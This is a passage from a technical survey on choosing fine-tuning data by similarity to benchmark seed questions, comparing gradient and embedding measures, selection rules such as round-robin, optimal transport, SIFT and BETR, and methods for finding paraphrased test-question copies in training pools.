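$$g_p = \sum_t \alpha_t \left(\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t) - e_{y_t}\right) h_t^{\top}$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ is a list with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha_t$ is a weight that selects the answer tokens. The bracketed term is the model's prediction error, $r_t$. The error at the correct token is −0.1 if the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, and −0.8 if it gives 0.2. Everything in the formula is available after a forward pass over the text, so the researcher avoids the compute-intensive backward pass through all the layers.

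The formula also makes clear how this measure differs from RDS+. For two items $p$ and $q$, the product of the gradients works out as

$$g_p \cdot g_q = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} \alpha_t \alpha_s\, (r_t \cdot r_s)(h_t \cdot h_s)$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of $p$ and $s$ over those of $q$. Two tokens add a large positive amount when both their hidden states and the model's errors on them are similar. RDS+ compares only the hidden states.

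LESSER processed the same pool in an estimated 3.2 hours instead of the 56 LESS needed. Part of the speed-up comes from using one version of the model instead of four, but LESSER was still 4.4 times as fast as LESS when LESS also used only one. Across four models, five tasks and three training-set sizes, test scores for LESSER and LESS differed by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 points for LESSER and random selection.

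The two methods nevertheless choose very different items. When each selected 5,000 items for Llama 2 7B, they had about 350 in common on average. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the median *rank correlation* between gradients from the last layer and from the full model was 0.52. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.) *LESSER* explains the similar test scores by comparing batches of 128 items instead of single items. After subtracting the direction that all batches share, the median gradient similarity was 0.29 between LESSER and LESS batches, compared with 0.53 between two LESS batches and 0.03 between RDS+ and LESS batches. Last-layer gradients are therefore a reasonable way to build a training set, but a poor guide to which single pool item is closest to a given test question.

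### Does a closer training set help more?

Nayak and colleagues tested whether these distances predict which training data helps a model. They ranked a pool of about 198,000 instructions by distance from the seeds, once each with LESS, RDS+ and a sentence-embedding model. They cut each ranking into ten equal bins, took the 500 closest items from each bin, and trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on each set. They did this for five tasks, covering hard reasoning puzzles, programming, school arithmetic, reading in nine languages and a difficult multi-subject exam called MMLU-Pro. If a measure captures what helps the model, the loss on the seeds should rise steadily from the closest bin to the farthest.

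Only LESS showed this pattern consistently, and its closest bin gave the lowest loss on all five tasks. For RDS+ and embeddings, the relation was weak or erratic. The farthest bin gave the lowest loss for RDS+ on the reasoning puzzles and for embeddings on MMLU-Pro.

*LESSER* repeated the test and found a mean rank correlation of 0.86 between bin and seed loss on Llama 2 7B. Over four models and the same five tasks, the mean was 0.71 for LESSER, 0.89 for LESS and 0.06 for RDS+. Each bin had only one training run, so individual values are noisy, but the gap between the gradient measures and RDS+ is large.

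The test favours gradient measures, however, because their formula predicts the loss on the same seeds used in the test, and some tasks had only eight or nine seeds. Scores on the separate test questions matter more, and these are mixed. With LESS, test scores fell as distance increased on four of the five tasks. Yet when Nayak and colleagues compared the closest bins, items chosen using embeddings gave higher test scores than those chosen using LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the seeds. One likely reason is that the loss depends on every word of a model answer, while the test may count only the final result. A training set can therefore make the model better at imitating the style of the seed answers without making it right more often.

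They also divided the closest bin into ten smaller ones. LESS distance still tracked the loss on the seeds, but test scores barely differed between the smaller bins. Many different training sets from the closest tenth of a pool may therefore work about equally well.

The link is weaker still for newer models. On Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, LESS still tracked the seed loss, but for SmolLM3 and Qwen3 the distance was a poorer guide to test scores in reasoning and programming. Nayak and colleagues call these models over-trained, meaning that they had already been trained on a great deal of text for their size. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 did better without the extra training. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it had little left to learn from the pool, or that test questions had leaked into its earlier training. *LESSER* points to a problem with the test itself, because many trained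 models failed to give their answers in the expected form and the MMLU-Pro scores therefore depended mainly on format.

The methods ranked differently when the pool changed. With 200,000 items from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection, LESS still predicted seed loss best, but RDS+ and embeddings often matched or beat it on test scores for reasoning, programming and arithmetic. LESS kept its lead in multilingual reading. So if a model trained on the closest questions by embedding fails to improve, the reason may be the measure or the pool. The researcher should try a second measure before concluding that training on related questions does not transfer.

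### Asking a language model

None of the numerical measures so far shows whether learning to solve one problem is enough to solve another, which is what matters for contamination. A language model can judge this directly. Spiesberger and colleagues gave a model pairs of training and test items and asked for a yes-or-no label, the type of relationship and an explanation. They counted a pair as a semantic duplicate if the training item posed the same task as the test item, posed a broader task that includes it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it.

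A judgement of whether one question covers another can depend on direction. An exercise on sorting a list by any rule covers sorting words by length, but practice at sorting words by length may not be enough for sorting by any rule. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the same in either order.

The verdict depends heavily on the definition in the prompt. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the ten-person puzzle would be a duplicate of the seating seed, but the alternating puzzle would not. A judge could decide that the password puzzle supplies the insight, since the subtraction is the hard part, or that it doesn't, since it doesn't involve rotation. For programming problems, Deng and colleagues' exact match is a firmer test, because the researcher can submit a program written for one problem to the other.

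Judging every pair takes too much computation, so researchers usually apply a faster measure first and send only the best matches to the judge. With 500 seeds and a pool of 300,000 questions, a shortlist of 100 per seed reduces the number of pairs from 150 million to 50,000. But if embeddings rank the password puzzle too low, it never reaches the judge. Judges also make errors, so researchers need to check a sample of their judgments by hand.

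### Why a fixed threshold does not work

Two questions can have a high cosine similarity without being copies. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, used a similarity cut-off to remove repetitive questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. With Google's Gemini embeddings, they found that a cut-off of 0.77 worked well for spotting questions that were too alike, such as the 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. These questions are alike only in form, since knowing when Turbo, Antioquia, was founded doesn't tell you when Motavita, Boyacá, was. The cut-off also missed some repetitive questions. In a second search, they used TF-IDF, read every pair that scored above 0.4, and removed another 207 questions, including several that asked in which episode of *South Park* something happens.

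The same cut-off would be useless for MuSR's story puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues used another embedding model, and the highest similarity between any MuSR item and the training data was only about 0.4. They read the top matches and found nothing resembling a MuSR puzzle. The embedding model alone doesn't explain the low figure, because it gave similarities above 0.8 for some programming problems. Long stories and short exercises produce different ranges of scores. With the small embedding model that Margalit and colleagues used, 0.4 is ordinary. Their 420 generated questions had an average similarity of 0.49 to their closest matches in MMLU, and only ten were similar enough to need a closer look.

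A score therefore needs a yardstick from the same benchmark and the same embedding model. Margalit and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour similarities within each benchmark. For benchmark questions $b_1, \dots, b_M$ and a pool item $p$, the researcher computes

$$n_j = \max_{k \neq j} \cos(b_j, b_k), \qquad s(p) = \max_j \cos(p, b_j)$$

and finds what share of the values $n_j$ lie below $s(p)$. If the share is 50%, the pool item is as close to the benchmark as a typical benchmark question is to its nearest neighbour. A similarity of 0.75 is just above the 95th percentile in GSM8K, so a pool item with that score deserves a careful reading. In MMLU, it falls between the median and the 95th percentile and is much less unusual. By this standard, more than 90% of the 420 generated questions were less similar to each of the three benchmarks than a typical benchmark question is to its own neighbour.

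A high percentile is a reason to read the pair, but it doesn't prove copying. Two generated puzzles about trains scored 0.86 and 0.87 against a GSM8K question, well above the 95th percentile for that benchmark. But in the GSM8K question the trains move apart and the solver must find the distance between them, while in the generated puzzles the trains approach each other and the solver must find when they meet.

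The yardstick can also be too lenient. Near-copies within MMLU push its 95th percentile up to 0.985, and the pair of questions about the cause of the seasons, which scores 0.89, falls below it. Margalit and colleagues did not count that pair as a duplicate because the two questions share only an elementary fact. A training study should count it, since a model that learns this fact from one question can pick the right option in the other. It is safer to group the benchmark's near-copies first and compute the yardstick from one question per group.

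A second check is to plant known copies in the pool. Margalit and colleagues added five word-for-word benchmark questions to each search, and the searches returned all of them with a similarity of 1. Reworded copies would be a harder and more useful test. If a researcher rewrote twenty test questions with new stories and numbers, and they scored between 0.55 and 0.80, a cut-off of 0.85 would miss them all.

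A TF-IDF similarity of 0.80 and an edit ratio of 80 are not equivalent, so Margalit and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each measure and flagged a question if it passed any of them. This catches more copies, but most of the false alarms then come from the measure with the loosest cut-off. Gradient similarity needs a baseline because training on almost any text moves the model in a common direction. *LESSER* found a median gradient similarity of 0.81 between two random batches of 128 items. That common direction had to be subtracted before the similarity could be used to identify which batches the researcher had selected for the same task.

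## Turning similarity scores into a training set

Comparing every pool item with every seed gives a table of similarities. With 50 seeds and 300,000 pool questions, the table has 15 million entries. The researcher needs a rule for turning it into a list of, say, 1,000 training questions. The number of items the rule may select is the *budget*. Different rules can produce very different training sets, even with the same seeds, pool and similarity measure.

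### Three seeds and six candidates

Suppose a researcher has three seeds. The seating seed is the puzzle about eight people at a round table, two of whom refuse to sit together. The dice seed asks for the chance that two dice add up to 9, and the remainder seed asks what remainder 7¹⁰⁰ leaves when divided by 5. The pool holds six candidates, and the budget is three:

- Three table puzzles repeat the seating seed with ten, twelve and nine people.
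- "Three dice" asks for the chance that at least one of three dice shows a six.
- "Common multiple" asks for the smallest number divisible by both 6 and 15.
- "Dice and divisibility" asks how many rolls of two dice give a total divisible by 3.

The similarities below are made up for illustration.

| Candidate | Seating seed | Dice seed | Remainder seed | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
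| Ten at a table | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Twelve at a table | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Nine at a table | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Three dice | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Common multiple | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Dice and divisibility | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Seven common rules choose five different sets:

| Rule | Selected items |
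|---|---|
| Highest similarity to any seed | Ten, twelve and nine at a table |
| Highest average similarity | Dice and divisibility, ten at a table, twelve at a table |
| Round-robin | Ten at a table, dice and divisibility, common multiple |
| Optimal transport | Ten at a table, three dice, dice and divisibility |
| Nearest-neighbour voting | Ten at a table, three dice, dice and divisibility |
| Voting with a penalty for near-copies | Dice and divisibility, three dice, common multiple |
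| SIFT | Ten at a table, dice and divisibility, three dice |

### Highest, average and round-robin

LESS (Xia et al.) uses the highest-similarity rule, which scores each candidate by its best match among the seeds and takes the top scorers. In the example, the table puzzles fill the whole budget because they all score at least 0.86 and no other candidate scores above 0.62. If a pool had thousands of seating puzzles, they could likewise fill a budget of 1,000, and the model would get no practice on questions like the other two seeds. The rule also favours kinds of question that tend to produce high similarities, such as short questions with a fixed form.

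Ranking by average similarity has a different weakness. If all embeddings have length 1, the average similarity of candidate $p$ to the seeds is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p \cdot q_j = p \cdot \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j\right)$$

so the rule amounts to a search with a single query, the mean of all the seeds. When the seeds cover unrelated topics, that mean is not especially close to any of them. The rule therefore prefers all-rounders such as the dice and divisibility question, and it still gives the other two places to near-identical table puzzles.

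Round-robin selection, which Ivison and colleagues used, cycles through the seeds, adding the most similar item still in the pool for each one until the budget runs out. The seating seed gets the ten at a table question, and the dice seed gets the dice and divisibility question. The remainder seed's best match was also dice and divisibility, but because that is already taken, it gets the common multiple question at 0.40. If the remainder seed had gone before the dice seed, the set would have included the three dice question instead of the common multiple question. With 50 seeds and a budget of 1,000, every seed gets 20 items, so no topic can crowd out the rest. But a seed with no good matches in the pool also gets 20 items, most of them poor.

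### Optimal transport and voting

Optimal transport avoids the dependence on turns by considering all the pairings together. It moves one distribution onto another in the way that minimizes a total, here the weighted sum of distances $\sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} d_{ij}$, where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the weight moved from seed $i$ to candidate $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Each of the $M$ seeds has weight $1/M$. With three seeds and three equally weighted items, this means pairing each seed with a different item. If distance is one minus similarity, the total for the round-robin set is (0.10 + 0.38 + 0.60)/3 = 0.36. Pairing the dice seed with the three-dice item and the remainder seed with the dice-and-divisibility item reduces the total to (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.45)/3 = 0.32.

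Finding the best set this way is impractical for a large pool. Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, replaced the requirement of equally weighted items with a penalty $G$ for uneven spreading:

$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\ \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}d_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,G(\gamma), \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}$$

Here $C$ is a scaling constant and $\alpha$ sets the balance between closeness and variety. Without the penalty, each seed would send all its weight to its nearest candidate. For one choice of $G$, Liu and colleagues proved that the best plan divides each seed's weight equally among its $K$ nearest candidates, with $K$ depending on $\alpha$. Each seed in effect votes for its $K$ nearest candidates, and a candidate's weight depends on how many votes it gets. With $K = 3$, "ten at a table", "three dice", and "dice and divisibility" get two votes each, and the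 others get one.

Near-copies distort such a vote. If 100 of a seed's nearest neighbours are copies of one text, that text gets 100 times the weight of any other neighbour. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate how crowded the pool is around each candidate $x_j$:

$$\rho_j = \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{f(x_j, x')^2}{h^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the distance between two items and $h$ is the radius within which they count as near-copies. An item with no near-copies has $\rho = 1$, because it counts itself, and an item with two exact copies has $\rho = 3$. Each candidate then counts as $1/\rho_j$ of an item, so each table puzzle in the example counts as about a third. For a value of $\alpha$ that gives $K = 3$ in the plain vote, the final weights are 1/2 for dice and divisibility, 1/6 each for three dice and common multiple, and 1/18 for each table puzzle.

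Taking the three largest weights now leaves out all the seating puzzles, even though one seed is about seating. Liu and colleagues avoid this by drawing items at random in proportion to their weights, so the seating puzzles together are as likely to be drawn as three dice.

The penalty applies to copies within the pool, so it does not affect a pool item that copies a test question unless the pool contains that item several times. A leaked question that appears only once in the pool has $\rho = 1$ and keeps its full weight.

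Liu and colleagues compared the penalised vote with the highest-similarity rule on a pool of 270,000 instructions, using gradient features for both. With 1% of the pool selected, the penalised vote raised the multilingual reading score from 59.0 to 63.6 for Mistral 7B and from 54.0 to 55.4 for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the highest-similarity rule scored slightly higher for both models. Part of the gain may come from training on more distinct items, because their method drew a new sample for each of four passes, while LESS trained on one fixed set. In a more direct test of the penalty, they duplicated 1% of the pool up to 1,000 times. The scores for their method held steady, while other methods lost about 2 points.

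### SIFT

*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of redundant neighbours. A prompt asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. Of the two nearest texts, one states his age and the other his date of birth, so the second adds almost nothing. The paper's method, SIFT, picks the text with his age and then one about his children.

SIFT chooses each item to reduce an estimate of the model's uncertainty about the prompt. For a seed $q$ and a set $X$ of items already selected, the estimate is

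$$\sigma^2_X(q) = k(q,q) - k_X(q)^{\top}\left(K_X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} k_X(q)$$

With embeddings of length 1, $k$ is the cosine similarity and $k(q,q) = 1$. The list $k_X(q)$ contains the similarities between the seed and the selected items. The matrix $K_X$ contains the similarities among the selected items, which allow SIFT to detect redundancy. The number $\lambda$ sets how much can still be learned from repeating an item.

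Suppose the first item has similarity $s$ to the seed. It reduces the uncertainty by $s^2/(1+\lambda)$, so the best first choice is simply the nearest neighbour (assuming no similarities are negative). For the second place, compare two options. Repeating the first item brings the total reduction to $2s^2/(2+\lambda)$. Adding an item that is unrelated to the first and has similarity $t$ to the seed brings it to $(s^2+t^2)/(1+\lambda)$. The new item is better when

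$$t^2 > \frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda}\, s^2$$

If the first item has a similarity of 0.90 and $\lambda = 0.1$, any unrelated item with a similarity above 0.20 is better than a repeat. With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold rises to 0.52. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore shifts the selection from variety towards closeness.

With several seeds, the researcher can add up their uncertainties. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, any two table puzzles have a similarity of 0.98, and other pairs of candidates have similarities between 0.15 and 0.53. SIFT first selects "ten at a table". It then selects "dice and divisibility", which reduces the total uncertainty by another 0.61, while "twelve at a table" would reduce it by only 0.03. For the last place, it selects "three dice", which reduces the total by 0.12, compared with 0.05 for "common multiple".

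Hübotter and colleagues tested SIFT on GPT-2, a small language model, with a pool of 210 million texts. For each test text, they retrieved the 200 nearest neighbours, chose 50 of them, and took one training step on each. Training on the 50 nearest neighbours cut prediction error to 78.3% of its original level, and SIFT cut it to 73.5%. Training 50 times on the single nearest text raised the error to 133.3%. SIFT did no better than nearest neighbours on court opinions or generated mathematics exercises, so its benefit for a pool of exam questions is uncertain. *Learning on the Job*, also by Hübotter and colleagues, used SIFT with whole benchmarks as seeds to select its practice sets.

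### Benchmark-targeted ranking

SIFT compares the selected items with one another, which becomes impractical when the budget is billions of documents. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* introduces a method for that scale, called benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR. It has five steps:

1. Embed more than 14,000 benchmark examples one by one, along with 10 million documents sampled from the pool, which is less than 0.1% of it.
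2. For each example, rank the 10 million documents by similarity.
3. Score each document by the best rank that any example gives it.
4. Train a small text classifier, FastText, to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest.
5. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

Sorting documents by their best rank for any example, rather than by raw similarity, keeps one topic from taking over. The document closest to a history question scores as well as the one closest to an arithmetic problem, even if the second match is much closer. The sort works much like a round-robin, taking the closest document to each example, then the second closest, and so on. To reach the top 10%, a document has to be among roughly the 200 nearest to at least one example. Even the top-ranked documents had similarities of only about 0.5, since web pages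 rarely look like test questions.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also reports the effect of changing one part of the method at a time. Each result is a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on ten benchmarks after training on 140 billion tokens. Without data selection, the average was 56.0.

| Part of the method | Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
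| Search queries | Individual examples | 62.2 |
| | Clusters of examples | 60.3–60.6 |
| | One average per benchmark | 59.5 |
| | One global average | 58.3 |
| Document score | Best match with any example | 62.2 |
| | Average relevance to all examples | 58.2 |
| Embedding model | GTE-Base, GTE-Large, Arctic-Embed | 61.9–62.5 |
| | GTE-Qwen2 | 60.1 |
| Final classifier | FastText | 62.2 |
| | Small language models | 61.5–61.9 |

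Searching with one global average and scoring by average relevance did almost equally badly. That fits the earlier algebra, which showed that averaging the similarities is the same as searching with the mean of the seeds. The match isn't exact, because BETR averages a function of the ranks instead. By comparison, three of the four embedding models gave almost the same result.

It is harder to explain why FastText's selection led to a higher benchmark average than the best language model's, since FastText labelled fewer documents correctly (75.4% against 82.4%). When the researchers skipped the ranking and trained FastText to separate benchmark questions from web pages, it was right 99.5% of the time, but the model trained on its selection averaged only 59.7. They suggest that the task was too easy to teach the classifier anything useful about which web pages to keep.

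All these averages come from the benchmarks whose training questions served as seeds, so they show which version targets those benchmarks best. A study of transfer may need a different version. With a pool of only 300,000 questions, a researcher can also skip the classifier and rank every question directly.

### How the rules compare

The rules are hard to compare using the studies that introduced them, because those studies also differ in other ways. Xia and colleagues combined gradients with the highest-similarity rule and selected 13,533 items. Ivison and colleagues combined hidden states with round-robin and usually selected 10,000 items from a different pool. Nayak and colleagues therefore used LESS gradients as the measure throughout and changed only the rule. They selected 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 items from their pool of about 198,000 and trained Llama 2 7B on each set.

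They also added their own rule, unbalanced optimal transport. The method still distributes each seed's full share of weight, but it only loosely constrains how much each candidate receives, so it can ignore candidates of little relevance. The researcher then selects the candidates with the most weight.

Round-robin tended to give the best test scores at small budgets, while unbalanced transport and the penalised vote did better at large ones. The highest-similarity rule trailed the others on three of the five tasks, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that it chose items close to only some of the seeds, as in the worked example. Random selection usually did worse than the targeted methods at small budgets, but as the budget grew it often matched or beat many of them.

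A plausible reason for the change is that round-robin selection goes further down each seed's list when the budget per seed is larger. With 81 seeds for the reasoning puzzles, a budget of 500 gives each seed about six items. With eight seeds for school arithmetic, a budget of 10,000 gives each seed 1,250, and many of these will be weak matches. Transport-based rules can use more of the budget for items that several seeds share. Whether a budget is small therefore depends on the number of seeds.

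The pattern broadly held for four newer models with the same pool, but it disappeared when Nayak and colleagues switched to the Dolci Instruct pool. There, no rule was consistently best across tasks, models and budgets, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets. They attribute this partly to the quality of both pools, since a random draw from a carefully assembled pool is already good training data. Round-robin is a sensible default for a small set because it is simple and covers every seed, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the rules.

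### Choosing the budget

As the budget grows, the training set becomes more like the pool as a whole. Take again the pool of 300,000 questions with 100 copies of test questions. Suppose another 1,900 items closely resemble the benchmark, and the similarity measure ranks the copies first and these close matches next:

| Budget | Close matches, including copies | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
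| 10,000 | 20% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 (the whole pool) | 0.7% | 0.03% |

At a budget of 1,000, the study tests what happens when a model practises on questions very like the benchmark's, while at 100,000 it mostly tests the effect of general practice. The larger training set still contains all 100 copies, though they make up a smaller share of it.

Nayak and colleagues prove a bound on how much a targeted set can gain over a random one. Write $L_{\text{random}}$ and $L_{\text{best}}$ for the test loss after training on $B$ random items and on the $B$ items closest to the seeds. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

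$$L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{best}} \le c\,(E_B + W_{\text{pool}} + W_{\text{best}}), \qquad E_B = \Delta\left(\frac{C_d}{B^{1/d}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2B}}\right)$$

The term $E_B$ bounds how far a random sample of $B$ items can be from the whole pool. Here $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $\Delta$ is the diameter of the region containing the pool, and $c$ and $C_d$ are constants. $W_{\text{pool}}$ and $W_{\text{best}}$ are the optimal-transport distances from the seeds to the pool and to the best set. Only $E_B$ is certain to shrink as the budget grows, which is consistent with random selection doing better at large budgets.

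But the bound explains little of that result. The gradient features have 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers $B^{-1/d}$ by only about 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues point out that the features may effectively have far fewer dimensions, which would make the term fall faster. The proof also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which isn't true for language models. The measured losses are better evidence. On MMLU-Pro, the gap in seed loss between random and targeted sets narrowed as the budget grew.

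How much data to keep also depends on the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a web pool and fitted curves to the results. Of these four shares, the best was 3% at 10²⁰ training operations and 30% at 10²³. A curve fitted to the best share grows by a factor of roughly 1.8 for each tenfold increase in computation. When the researchers fixed the model's size and only trained it for longer, the best share rose much more slowly.

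These figures are for pretraining on web text and may not carry over to a few thousand exam questions. A researcher can train on sets of several sizes, such as 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions, and record the similarity of the last question selected for each seed in each set. If a gain appears only with the smallest set, it depends on the closest matches in the pool, so those are the first to check for copies.

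## Finding and removing copies of test questions

A researcher who has selected 1,000 questions still has to find out how many are copies of test questions. A filter that is adequate for a random sample of the pool can be much too weak for a retrieved set, because the search finds copies as well as related questions.

### How a search concentrates copies

Suppose a pool of $N$ items contains $D$ duplicates of test questions, and a search returns $B$ items, including a fraction $r$ of the duplicates. Duplicates make up $D/N$ of the pool and $rD/B$ of the retrieved set, so the search multiplies their share by

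$$\frac{rD/B}{D/N} = \frac{rN}{B}$$

A search that keeps only the closest one in a thousand training items can multiply the share of duplicates by up to 1,000, and the increase may be close to that for programming exercises. Among the 0.1% of Olmo 3 training items closest to an MBPP exercise, 40% are semantic duplicates, from which Spiesberger and colleagues estimate an overall rate of about 4 in 10,000 (0.4 × 0.001). This estimate leaves out any duplicates outside the closest 0.1%, so if there are some, the overall rate is higher and the factor is below 1,000.

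MBPP is probably an extreme case, because its exercises are short beginner tasks that many people have written before. For CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, the same researchers found only a few duplicates per problem on average. The share of duplicates therefore has to be measured separately for each retrieved set.

### Matching runs of words

Many developers still filter training data by matching runs of words. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source language models, the developers stored every run of eight tokens from the benchmark questions in an index. They looked up each eight-token run from the training data in this index, extended any match token by token, and removed the document if its score reached 0.85. In the worst-affected part of the data, they found matches in 0.026% of documents. They warn that the filter will not find a benchmark question that has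 been paraphrased or translated.

A pair of questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, illustrates the weakness. The test set asks "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training set asks "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The longest run of words they share is "how many". The example comes from Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, who also measured how well different filters work. They scored each filter by combining its *precision* $P$, the share of flagged pairs that really are copies, with its *recall* $R$, the share of copies that it flags:

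$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Matching runs of ten words scored between 0.82 and 1 on word-for-word copies of questions from three MMLU subjects, but 0 on every set of reworded or translated copies. Word matching can also raise false alarms in multiple-choice tests, because unrelated questions may share answer options. For example, two unrelated questions about group theory had the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True".

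Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven filters to semantic duplicates they had already confirmed. These included the 13-word matching used for GPT-3, the 50-character matching used for GPT-4, and the full procedures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All seven together caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

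These rates are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which removed many of the copies that were easiest to find. Spiesberger and colleagues also count much more than reworded questions as duplicates. A language model sorted confirmed pairs by type and classified 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs as different problems with the same algorithm. It classified only 10% and 19% as paraphrases in the same language.

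Whether such pairs are contamination is debatable. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. But spotting this replacement is arguably the hard part of the exercise, and a model wouldn't learn it from the training item. Someone who studies transfer might well want to keep this pair to see whether practice on the second problem helps with the first.

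### Setting an embedding threshold

*What Should We Remove?* measured how many copies various embedding cut-offs catch and how many other questions they remove. It used six benchmarks and 16 collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which contain about 1.67 million items in all. Two reviewers labelled pairs of training and test questions without seeing the similarity scores. The precision and recall below come from three collections that the study set aside for this purpose, and the last column covers all 16.

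| Rule for removing an item | Precision | Recall | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Similarity of 0.98 or more | 70% | 30% | 1,106 |
| Similarity of 0.95 or more | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Similarity of 0.90 or more | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Similarity of 0.85 or more | 28% | 97% | 7,701 |
| Similarity of 0.80 or more | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
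| Mainly a language-model judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

Each similarity rule also removes whatever the word-overlap rule catches, and a cut-off of 0.98 removes almost nothing more. No cut-off reaches 90% on both measures. The figures are also a poor guide to other data, since precision at a cut-off of 0.90 was only 22% in the remaining 13 collections.

The reviewers did not count a problem as a copy if it had the same template but different numbers and a different answer. This standard is narrower than Spiesberger and colleagues', and the ten-person seating puzzle would not count as a copy under it. In a sample of 80 training items, a cut-off of 0.80 removed 59, and the reviewers judged 52 of these to be distinct problems. Some of the 52 may be duplicates under Spiesberger and colleagues' broader definition.

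Yang and colleagues found a similar pair in GSM8K, where a test problem about the ages of Emil's relatives has a counterpart that uses Diane's friends and different numbers. They leave open whether this is contamination. It is best to decide this before cleaning, or to label such items separately and report results with and without them.

In other kinds of data, false alarms can also outnumber real copies. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched Tülu 3, a collection of training data for chat models, with a cosine cut-off of about 0.8. They found matches for 83% of GSM8K questions and every HumanEval problem. A language-model judge confirmed matches for 4.4% of the GSM8K questions and 46.3% of the HumanEval problems. They describe judging only a subset of the matches, so the true figures may be higher. A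 search for matching runs of eight words found copies of 0.15% of GSM8K questions and no HumanEval problems. For HumanEval, the cosine search therefore greatly overcounted copies, and the eight-word search missed them.

### Searching first and judging afterwards

Developers now often combine a similarity shortlist with a language-model judge. Yang and colleagues described an early version in 2023:

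1. For each test question, find the $k$ training items with the most similar embeddings.
2. Show each pair to a strong language model (they used GPT-4) and ask whether the training item is a reworded version of the test question.
3. Flag the pair if the answer is yes.

This method scored at least 0.94 on the MMLU copies, including those in Chinese, and at least 0.97 on copies of HumanEval problems, including translations into other programming languages. But half of the pairs in these tests were copies and half were random, and random pairs are easy to tell from copies. A retrieved training set contains many questions that closely resemble test questions but aren't copies, and these are much harder to tell from copies.

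Yang and colleagues then ran the method on real training data. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming tasks that a language model wrote, they found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems. They also found reworded versions of 79 MATH test questions (1.6% of the test set) in MATH's own training split.

The pipeline for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shortlists pairs of training items and benchmark questions by combining word overlap with embedding similarity between parts of the two texts. A language model then reads each pair, and the pipeline removes a training item if the model finds severe contamination with any benchmark question. The model flagged about 3% of the pairs it read. The pipeline removed 20,671 items, about 0.09% of the post-training data, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. The developers tested the pipeline on contamination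 they created by adding typing errors to test questions, cropping them, or having a language model paraphrase, translate or generalise them. They argue that contamination can also make the final model worse, because developers use the same benchmarks to choose which saved version to keep.

A search that finds no copies can be uninformative if it shortlists too few pairs for checking. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They shortlisted 190 pairs using shared phrases and TF-IDF, without embeddings, and a judge flagged none of them. For GSM8K, the judge read 15 of about two million pairs. Copies are unlikely here because the training tasks are long computer jobs, such as reconciling payroll records. In a pool of mathematics problems, however, the same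 procedure could easily leave a reworded question off the shortlist.

The 98% recall of the judge-based rule in *What Should We Remove?* also counts only copies that an earlier step had shortlisted. There is little evidence that the rule spares distinct problems. It removed only six of the 80 training items in the sample, and the reviewers confirmed no mistakes among those six but could not decide one case.

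### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

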